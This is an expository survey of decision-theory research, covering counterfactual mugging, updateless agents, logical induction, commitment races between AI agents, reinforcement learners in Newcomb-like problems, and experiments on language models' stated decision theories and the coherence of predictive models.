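Favouring the ex ante standpoint, before the coin is tossed, needs an argument of its own. That standpoint can seem neutral, like an arbitrator between the agent that will see heads and the agent that will see tails, because the agent doesn't yet know how the coin will land and has reason to care about both outcomes. But the agent that sees tails has no reason to accept the arbitrator's decision unless it already thinks the other's payoff should count. Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons for acting can guarantee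 that an agent's life will be expected to go best as judged from every point in time. Any theory therefore has to favour some standpoint.

One argument for keeping to the plan is that learning the coin landed tails doesn't reveal a mistake in it. People usually trust their later judgment because they know more by then. Demski gives the example of someone who plans to go to a shop and learns that it is closed. They are right to change their mind, but they should have planned to go only if the shop was open. The plan to pay Omega already covers the possibility of tails, so the agent learns nothing from the result about which plan was best beforehand. The agent does learn that it won't get the payoff that made the plan attractive, and a critic will say that this is the information that matters.

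### Binding oneself where possible

A sophisticated chooser doesn't have to settle this dispute. It binds itself in advance if the loss from doing so is small enough, and otherwise acts on what it knows at the time. It can agree with Demski about which agents to build and with Leong's case for refusing once the coin has landed. But if binding is impossible, a sophisticated traveller dies in the desert, and a sophisticated agent that foresees Omega's game gets nothing from it.

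If the agent doesn't foresee the game, its loss depends on when one measures it. Suppose it once put the chance of meeting Omega at one in a million. A binding commitment to pay was then worth about half a cent, so the agent was right not to spend even a penny on one. The loss is $4,950 only for someone who knows that the game is taking place but not how the coin has landed, and Nesov's agent was never in that position. Defenders of policy selection aren't persuaded by this, because they think an agent can follow the better policy without buying a commitment.

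Leong considered a more practical reason to pay, which is that the case for refusing might be wrong. If paying is worth $4,950 on one view and −$100 on the other, an agent should pay if its credence in the first view is above about 2%. As he noted, this may be sensible advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but it doesn't help establish which view is correct. The calculation also assumes that the two figures are comparable.

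### Payoffs that the agent knows are unreal

The answer also depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose that after seeing tails, it values each dollar it would have received on heads as much as k real dollars. Paying is then worth

k × 10,000 − 100

so it is better than refusing if k is above 0.01. If the agent values unreal dollars in the same way after heads, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 + k) before the toss. This is positive even when k is 0, so the agent favours the policy beforehand whether or not it cares about unreal payoffs. What it does on tails depends on k.

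An agent with k above 0.01 can condition fully on tails and still pay, because it cares about what would have happened on heads even though it has no credence in heads. An updateless agent behaves as if k were 1, since it gives heads and tails equal weight even after seeing the result.

Demski argued that learning how the coin landed shouldn't change an agent's preferences, and that those preferences are inconsistent if the agent wants its later self to pay but then refuses. But an agent with k = 0 may have wanted as much real money as possible throughout, and refused because it learned which payoff was real. Leong asked why an agent couldn't be indifferent to its counterfactual selves, and expected utility theory does permit this indifference.

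Leong eventually found what he considered a satisfactory reason to pay in the symmetric mugging, where always refusing costs the agent real money. A commenter objected that paying there brings a real reward because the agent's choices on heads and tails are linked, so an agent could pay in the symmetric case and still refuse in the original. Leong conceded this but thought the symmetric case still counted against the principle that agents should consider only possibilities consistent with what they know. He suggested asking for $200 on one outcome and $100 on the other, so that deciding to pay in one case wouldn't automatically settle the other.

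If the agent is sure that it isn't a simulation, someone who thinks it should pay in a single, unforeseen mugging must therefore hold either that the agent cares about payoffs it knows to be unreal, or that an act can be rational because it belongs to the policy that was best under credences the agent no longer has. Someone who thinks a self-interested agent should refuse can argue that its reasons depend only on outcomes it still considers possible. But on that premise Parfit's traveller has no reason to pay once she reaches town, so anyone who defends it must accept that some rational agents will die in the desert when agents with another decision rule would live. Gauthier's test allows an agent to pay the driver and refuse Omega, but only on the further premise that an agent should compare the result of keeping a commitment with what it would have had without one. This comparison stops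 the farmer from making a promise worth 6.4 when his alternative is worth 5.

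## Arguments over the prior and the time of commitment

Even if an agent should choose its policy in advance, its choice depends on its prior beliefs, and a small difference in those beliefs can reverse the choice. An agent that pays Omega $100 because the coin was fair is also assuming that it is dealing with Omega, but anyone could tell the same story and ask for the money without tossing a coin.

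Let g be the share of mugging games that are genuine. The rest are frauds that always ask for $100, and the agent can't tell the two kinds apart. Paying is worth $4,950 in a genuine game and −$100 in a fraudulent one, so a policy of paying is worth

EU(pay) = g × 4,950 − (1 − g) × 100

Refusing earns nothing, so paying is the better policy only when g, the share of games that are genuine, exceeds about 2%. At 5%, paying gains an average of $152.50 per game, and at 1% it loses $49.50. To estimate g, the agent must count games rather than requests, because frauds ask every time while Omega asks only on tails. When 2% of games are genuine, only about 1% of requests are. The value of g may also depend on the policy, because an agent with a reputation for paying strangers will attract more frauds.

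### Lizard World

Abram Demski's Lizard World is a more extreme case. An agent starts with credence 0.5 that it will live on Earth, where it will meet Omega, and 0.5 that it will live in Lizard World. The lizards admire updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. An updateless agent with this prior refuses Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. If its credence in Lizard World is only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion has the same effect, assuming every dollar is worth as much as the last. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a large enough reward from the lizards for refusing to pay drivers makes refusal the traveller's best policy, even though it means she dies in the desert.

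No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, causes a similar problem. Demski argues that evidence doesn't help an updateless agent here. An updating agent that finds itself on Earth stops considering the lizards, while an updateless agent also sees that it is on Earth but still carries out the policy that was best when it might have been going to Lizard World.

One reply is that the prior is at fault, and that a reasonable prior would give such worlds hardly any weight. Demski answers that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world it doesn't yet know, and that a broad prior includes many strange worlds. Updating agents can have bad priors too. An agent convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples won't eat any, and it may see nothing in its lifetime that changes its mind. But an updateless agent has this problem as well as the one with the lizards.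 Another possible reply is that every world that rewards updating is matched by one that punishes it. Demski accepts that some of these worlds would cancel out but doubts that all would.

### Learning from a fixed prior

Demski also imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying on tails. After 100 weeks, an agent that keeps paying has lost $10,000. If every dollar counts the same, an updateless agent has as much reason to pay in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then.

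He sketches one way to justify stopping, which is to treat the policy as a bargain between the version of the agent that sees heads and the version that sees tails. Suppose each has $500, Omega will come five times, and the bargain maximizes the product of what they end up with. Paying n times then gives

(500 − 100n) × (500 + 10,000n)

This is highest when n is 2, at 6.15 million, just ahead of 6.1 million when n is 3, so the agent pays twice and then stops. The sketch assumes that both versions would have nothing if they failed to agree. But the version that sees tails could keep its $500 by refusing every time, so it isn't clear why it would bargain.

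None of this means that updateless agents can't learn. A policy can prescribe different acts after different evidence, and often the best one does. Whether it does depends on the prior, as another of Demski's examples shows. An AI doesn't know whether it ought to make rainbows or puppies, gives each possibility credence 0.5, and will later find out. Rainbows are slightly easier to produce, so making them is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, while making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Now suppose that whichever of the two matters, it matters equally in the situation the AI is in and in the one it would have been in had the evidence come out the other way. The policies have these expected values:

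| Policy | Only actual results matter | Results in the other case matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the right-hand column, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours", because they concern what happens in possibilities other than their own, and they are hard to exclude from a broad prior. He concludes that designers unsure which prior or values are correct would want the AI to update on that question, even if they wanted it to be updateless about coin tosses.

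### A mugging on a digit of pi

So far we have assumed that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Real agents have limited computing power, so they also learn by thinking. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens with the question of what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is. Someone who can't work it out has little choice but to treat all ten digits as equally likely, though nine of them are impossible. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that calculation alone would settle.

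In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, with even standing for tails and odd for heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case credence 0.5, so it favours a policy of paying, just as it did with the coin. A better reasoner knows from the start that the digit is 8, so it sees that the policy can only lose $100. The two agents may have made the same observations, but they choose different policies because one has done more arithmetic.

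It is unclear what Omega should predict. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do on finding it even, but an agent that checks will find it odd. Nesov answers that Omega edits a copy of the agent's program, replacing the part that calculates the digit with the answer "even", and sees whether the edited program pays. One reader objected that the result then depends on how Omega edits the program, and asked what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov thought the editing would be much harder in that case, since an agent's reasoning uses facts about small numbers throughout. The difficulty disappears if the agent takes Omega's word for the digit, because Omega can run the unedited program on the message "the digit is even".

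Another reader pointed out that Omega could have looked up the digit first and picked one that let it collect. Nesov stipulates that Omega didn't do this, but an agent that met such an offer would have to judge for itself whether Omega had, much as it has to estimate the share of frauds.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even after doing the calculation. Suppose an AI must write a program that will face this kind of mugging on the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will have time to. Making the program pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and at even odds the AI should accept. So it writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI should act as it would want its successor to act, it must keep giving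 weight to situations it has proved impossible.

Many people who are content to be updateless about coins are unwilling to be updateless about calculations. They can give weight to observations that didn't happen, but not to other results of a calculation that couldn't have come out differently. The line between the two is hard to draw, though. A reader of the same post imagines an ordinary fact written down inside a safe that you can open only by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then seems to be the same as not knowing the solution. An agent that updates on its calculations also forgoes $4,950, judged by the standards it had before making them.

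Logical uncertainty also conflicts with the probability axioms. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of pi, so an agent certain of those axioms can't consistently have a credence of 0.5 that a given digit is odd. A policy selector with limited computing power therefore needs something other than an ordinary prior.

### Choosing early how to use later thinking

A logical inductor is a program that assigns credences to mathematical claims and revises them as it runs. It treats the credences as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

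Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes using one inductor at two points in its run. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for a million steps. The agent pauses the inductor after, say, a thousand steps and uses its credences at that point to compare policies. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's credences after a million steps and returns an act. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, lets the inductor finish, and does what the policy prescribes.

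In the mugging on a digit of pi, an agent that can't calculate the digit in a thousand steps adopts a policy of paying. After a million steps it knows that the digit is even, and it pays. As with the coin, paying is the better policy as long as the agent's early credence in the outcome that brings the reward is above about 1%.

The same procedure helps an agent that can out-think its predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent and fills the closed box only if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take that box alone. An agent that thinks for the full time can work out what the predictor has done, so it takes both boxes. The predictor comes to expect this and leaves the closed box empty. Demski's agent decides to take only the closed box before it knows the predictor's decision. If the predictor can follow the agent's early reasoning,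 it fills the box.

The proposal appears to fail in a case called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random to find out what it leads to, and a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses during one of these experiments. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually refuse to cross at any other time, even though crossing would be safe. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and a reader doubted it.

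The larger difficulty is deciding how long the early run should be. If it is too long, the inductor will already know the digit and choose a policy of refusing. If it is too short, its credences may be nonsense, and the agent will bind itself to a policy based on them. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski's follow-up, notes that logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs after short runs. An inductor that knew how bad its early credences were could choose a policy of waiting, but nothing guarantees that it will know this. Demski calls the proposal a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on the length of the early run. A shorter run lets the agent pay in muggings on easier digits, but it also requires the agent to take stranger possibilities seriously.

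A reader of the 2017 post suggested using an even briefer run to decide how to use the brief one. Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on these models, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also more influence to the earliest and silliest beliefs. He thinks the problem has no general solution. To know which facts the agent would be better off not using, someone must already have thought about them or be lucky in the choice of prior. Soto would therefore look for rules that suit the situations agents are likely to face.

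### Commitment races

The timing of an agent's commitment matters even more when others are also choosing policies. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because swerving is then the other driver's best option. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

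Speed here is measured by how little an agent thinks before committing, not by clock time. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to any commitment it learns of before making its own. The more it thinks about its opponent, the more likely it is to discover such a commitment, so it has a reason to commit before thinking much. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the least informed decision. Each wants the other to have to respond to its commitment, but choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act, and they are trying to do it with less thought.

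Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee the danger might commit too early, because each gains individually from committing sooner, although all would gain from learning more first. Some object that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that an AI could make a commitment unbreakable by rewriting its own code, which people can't do, and that some AIs might have less to fear from retaliation.

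Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless doesn't let agents escape these races, because their priors may differ. Suppose a crash is worth −10 to each driver, swerving while the other drives on is worth −1, and driving on while the other swerves is worth 0. Each driver is 95% confident that the other will foresee a commitment to drive on and will swerve. Committing then has an expected value of −0.5, against −1 for swerving, so both commit and each gets −10. Each driver's policy was the best one under its own prior. A driver that was only 80% confident would have valued the commitment at −2 and swerved.

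Agents also can't count on having the same prior. Demski points out that people's beliefs tend to agree because they have long been learning about the same world. An agent that ignores what it has learned in order to choose impartially loses much of what it shares with others.

In reply to Soto, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide from its prior which information its acts should depend on. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who responds to what her opponent does avoids a crash, but this lets her opponent force her to swerve. She can prevent that by ignoring what her opponent does, but then she may crash.

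### When ideas of fairness clash

Agents might avoid these conflicts by committing only to resist unfair demands, but they may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments lead them to war.

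Even a small disagreement can lead to a fight. Suppose two AIs are dividing a dollar. The first values its share in proportion to the money, and the second values its share at the square root of the money. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7 cents, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second 38.2 cents. If the first demands its Nash share and the second demands its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they fight because their demands add up to about $1.05, five cents more than they have to divide.

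A more flexible commitment would limit the damage. The first AI considers 33.3 cents a fair share for the second. When the second demands 38.2, the first could agree 93% of the time and refuse otherwise. The second's expected utility would then be no higher than if it had asked for 33.3, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. The two would fight in 7% of such disputes instead of all of them. But Soto notes that any rule for discouraging unfair demands is itself a commitment, and that the other side might have committed to punishing agents whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.

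*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

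### Revising the prior

An agent may also commit itself before it has thought of the possibility that matters most. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, deals with this case. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its original policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of everything it can think of now, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. This isn't conditioning, because the agent had no earlier credence in the new possibility to update.

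Their example is a game of Chicken with the payoffs above. Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. She plans to drive on whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead the predictor drives on, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy" and drive on regardless. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a prior credence of 0.2. Her payoffs are then:

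| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average under the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: drive on | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded: swerve if the predictor drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the revised credence is above 0.1, an open-minded Alice swerves. If it is below 0.1, she drives on. A normal predictor would have swerved against that policy, so a predictor who drives on must be crazy, and Alice is certain to crash. She is still updateless, so she doesn't use the predictor's action as a reason to reject her policy, even though that action made her think of the new possibility.

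When the revised credence is 0.2, being open-minded saves her from crashing into crazy predictors, but she gives up a commitment that worked against normal ones. A normal predictor can foresee that if he drives on, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he drives on. By her revised prior, she loses 1 whenever she meets him. She could prevent this by keeping to her old policy whenever a revision would let someone exploit her, but then her policy would be worth −2 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best ex ante and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. A critic can reply that agents would then continue the commitment race by competing to influence what their opponents think of.

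The agent also needs a way to decide what its prior should have been. If Alice treated normal and crazy predictors as equally likely, she would revise her credence to 0.5. Macé and colleagues suggest that she might do better to consider what kinds of evolution could have produced her opponents. According to one popular principle, new possibilities shouldn't change the relative credences of the old ones, but this doesn't settle how much credence to give the new ones. Critics add that thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to change those relative credences.

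An open-minded agent may eventually want to become closed-minded. It might distrust the beliefs it would form later, or want to save computing power by fixing its policy. Opponents might also be able to simulate a fixed policy more easily and so take it more seriously as a commitment, which would again give the agent a reason to stop thinking early.

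## Experiments with learning agents and language models in predictor problems

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Such training might seem to produce the best ex ante policy without anyone designing the agent to be updateless. Over 1,000 rounds of counterfactual mugging, a program that always pays on tails earns about $4.95 million, and one that always refuses earns nothing. Training that keeps the higher-earning program would therefore keep the one that pays.

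This argument works for training methods that compare whole policies by their total reward, but many methods assign credit to single actions. In rounds where the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The program receives the $10,000 in other rounds, where the coin lands heads and it takes no action that could earn credit. A method that compares the two actions after tails will learn to refuse, however long it runs. In a comment on IAFF-User-111's *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that updateless and evidential agents differ from causal ones only if a policy is evidence about the world beyond the effects of following it.

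### Learners that value single actions

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved results about how value-based learners, a common type, behave in environments that respond to their policy. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each action in each situation, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days has fewer accidents on those days and loses little time. But once other drivers know that such cars are always cautious, they cut in front of them, and caution has worse results than it did in the trial.

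In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box always contains 5. The closed box contains 10 with probability p, which is also the probability that the learner takes only that box. The average rewards are

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time finds that one box earns 9 on average and both earn 14, so it starts taking both more often. The closed box is then full less often, so both averages fall, but they still differ by 5. If the learner settles on a policy, it will take both boxes every time and earn 5.

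In general, Bell and colleagues show that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one in which every action is optimal given that the agent has that policy. If another action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that stopped trying to take both boxes early enough could keep taking one box indefinitely, because it would never find out that taking both would earn more given its policy.

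Some learners never settle on a policy. In a case called Death in Damascus, you die if you are in the city where Death expects you to be, so your best policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. This policy is ratifiable, but a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't follow it, so it keeps switching between the cities. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, a learner that randomized more smoothly reached the best mixture when it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

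An agent in Newcomb's problem has no observation to update on, but the theorem also applies to counterfactual mugging. After tails, refusing yields more than paying whatever the agent's policy is, so a policy of paying isn't ratifiable and a value-based learner can't converge to it.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues assume that the predictor knows how often the learner takes one box but not what it will do in a particular round. If the predictor instead forecasts each action with some fixed accuracy, this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With the usual prizes and 90% accuracy, taking one box earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $101,000, so the learner learns to take one. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016)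 reports that standard algorithms reached what it calls the maximum-expected-utility solution. Better forecasts don't help in the mugging, because no single round contains both a payment on tails and the reward on heads.

Retraining can fail in the same way as learning from single actions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns environments that change in response to the deployed policy. Earlier methods repeatedly looked for the best policy in the environment that the last policy had produced. In Newcomb's problem, this means holding the chance of a full box fixed and choosing both boxes. These methods aim for a policy that is stable under retraining, which may not be the best one. The 2025 paper's goal is an algorithm that finds the best policy. Bell and colleagues also mention learners that assign values to whole policies. Earlier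 work had shown that these learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

An agent's behavior can also depend on where its reward comes from. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on an action's expected utility, either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may determine what the agent does. An overseer who reasons causally and doesn't check what the boxes contain could therefore teach an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

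### An agent that knows the rules

An agent that compares whole policies can avoid the learner's mistake if it knows how its environment responds to them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of possible environments instead of assigning a probability to everything it is unsure of. It then works out each policy's lowest expected reward across the set and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

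The infra-Bayesian updating rule partly resembles updatelessness. Ordinary conditioning discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, whereas this rule keeps their expected reward as a separate term, so that later evaluations stay consistent with earlier ones. In counterfactual mugging, this term could preserve the value of the $10,000 after the coin has landed tails. However, the rule also includes a later rescaling step, and in the simplest case, where the agent has no uncertainty of the worst-case kind, it reduces to ordinary conditioning.

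The Newcomb experiment doesn't test this rule, because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses. The open box contains $1 and the closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α. The closed box is then full with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), and taking both boxes always adds $1, so the policy is worth

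(20α − 11) × p + 11 − 10α

The expected payoff increases with p when α is above 0.55 and decreases when α is below it. At an accuracy of 0.75, for example, always taking one box earns $7.50 on average and always taking both earns $3.50. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it, and earned about the maximum expected payoff from the formula.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the 1,000 episodes only averaged out chance. The experiment confirms that the program finds the best policy when it knows how its environment works, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn from experience that the environment responds to its policy. It also doesn't show that worst-case reasoning has any advantage, since an ordinary agent with the same information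 could make the same choices by comparing the policies' expected rewards. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent would also take one box, though they think it would do so for the wrong reason.

Another of their experiments concerns bad priors. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had given them a prior credence of only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it about 40 units short of the best possible reward, while a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior fell short by 0.4.

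### Asking language models

Anyone can ask a language model what it would do in Newcomb's problem. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about such problems. Some have correct answers and measure capability, while others ask for the model's own view, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a forum post from early 2026, Oesterheld's team found that models that did well on the capability questions were more likely to favour taking one box. So were models that did well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

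More capable models may reason better about predictors, or recall more of what people have written about them. Readers of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which reported a similar informal test in June 2025, noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name from LessWrong that few philosophers would use.

The early-2026 post asked seven models for their "personal" answers: ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. All seven chose one box. The post then asked whether they would change their answer if the prize in the closed box were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes, four models still chose one box, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

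The author suggests that models that switched weren't reasoning from principle. But with a prize of $1,001, taking one box is the better policy only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy and calculated that one box was worth about $991 and both about $1,010. An updateless agent with that assumption would also take both. Grok did the same calculation and still chose one box, which is hard to justify on any of the theories discussed here.

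These answers are weak evidence even of what the models would say if asked again. The author used only a few prompts, thought that the word "personal" might have influenced the answers, and noted that a proper test would need thousands of runs. The models also had nothing at stake. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) points out that a model's stated answer might not predict its behaviour, and that an agent facing a fallible predictor has a reason to advertise that it takes one box. In its pilot results, cooperating with a twin was less popular than taking one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

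### Training a model to defect against itself

Reward can also change the answers models give. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a later model in the same series. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

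For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and scored each one by its average result against the others. They then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8, and a defector scores 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group that always cooperates averages 1 and a group that always defects averages 0. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly cover this method, because it adjusts the model's policy directly and doesn't keep a value for each action. But the method has the same weakness, since it rewards a response for outscoring the others in its group even if the policy behind it makes the whole group worse off.

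After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' set, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two moved the other way. Seven of the 24 involved a predictor. The training prompts never mentioned decision theory, so the effect extended beyond the games.

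A model that defects in these games may not be reasoning causally. If it has learned exactly how often it cooperates, its next choice gives it no further evidence about its copy, so evidential decision theory also recommends defecting. The models' answers to abstract questions are better evidence that their outlook has changed. The experimenters caution that they designed the training to make the effect easy to produce, that developers are unlikely to train models on such obvious twin dilemmas, and that other training might easily reverse the change. They also report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in 100 out of 100 trials, though a model may not act on the theory it endorses.

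### Cases that would reveal an updateless model

One-boxing is not evidence that a model is updateless. Of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues compared, only updating causal theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the early-2026 test, the models that answered also chose to smoke in a case where one gene causes both smoking and cancer. This is evidence that the models do not follow the simplest form of evidential theory, but updating functional theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking, so the two choices together still do not show whether the models update.

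To tell the difference, a test needs an observation that makes the sacrifice look pointless. For an agent that is sure it isn't a simulation, the theories recommend the following:

| | Updating evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, with the million visible | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in town | Refuse | Pay |
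| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Pay |

Searches found no 2026 test of models' own choices in the last three cases. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* leaves the hitchhiker for future work. The closest is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses a set of Newcomb-like questions to measure how similar two models are. One question is whether someone about to face transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask, but it tests whether the model understands her situation, not what the model would do in it.

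A proper test would require the agent to decide after the observation, since even an updating agent agrees beforehand that paying is the better policy. Results from the hitchhiker problem would be hard to interpret, because a model might pay only out of training to keep promises. Counterfactual mugging involves no promise, but a model might recite an answer it had read on a forum. Changing the odds would help detect this. If the coin had less than about a 1% chance of landing heads, an updateless agent would refuse to pay, but a model repeating the usual answer might still pay.

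*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, describes environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. An experimenter could use such an environment to stage a counterfactual mugging with real rewards. But a model that knew about the simulation might pay because it suspected that it was the simulated copy, not because it was updateless. The experimenter could avoid this by basing the forecast on a record of the model's earlier choices.

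## Measurements of exploitable updating in trained predictors

Testing whether a model is updateless requires a staged dilemma, but anyone with a copy of a predictor can check whether a bookmaker could exploit its updates. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) developed such a check and applied it to more than a dozen kinds of statistical and machine-learning model. Few of these models update by exact conditioning. Users instead refit an approximation, train the network further or add the new data to its context, and none of these procedures guarantees that later predictions will be coherent with earlier ones.

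### The average later prediction

Suppose a model has seen some tosses of a bent coin and gives any future toss a 0.6 probability of landing heads. It will see one more toss, Z, and then predict the toss after that, Y. To find out where its prediction for Y is heading, one can draw Z from the model's own forecast, update a copy of the model on it, record the new prediction, and average the results over many repetitions. Reason and colleagues call the model coherent if this average equals its present prediction. If P is the present prediction for Y and Q is the average later one, the condition is

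P = Q, where Q = P(Z is heads) × (prediction after heads) + P(Z is tails) × (prediction after tails)

This is the martingale property, with the model's own forecasts supplying the weights. Here are two models that start from the same prediction:

| | Prediction now | After heads | After tails | Average later prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent model | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Incoherent model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

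The coherent model has seen two heads and one tail, and predicts by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to its counts. The incoherent model updates too much after seeing tails.

The property matters because data generated by a model contain no new information about the world. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company uses a model to generate results for the other 50 one at a time, feeding each back in before generating the next. Any single set of generated results may move the model's predictions up or down, but over many sets the changes should average to zero. If they don't, the predictions are shifting systematically without new information. Falck and colleagues found that this happens in some language models.

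*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) builds a form of Bayesian inference from a sequence of predictions that satisfies the property, without first choosing a prior over hidden parameters. The property is weaker than the usual Bayesian assumption that the order of the data doesn't matter. Reason and colleagues extend it to any target and any batch of new data, so a model may be coherent for one question and incoherent for another.

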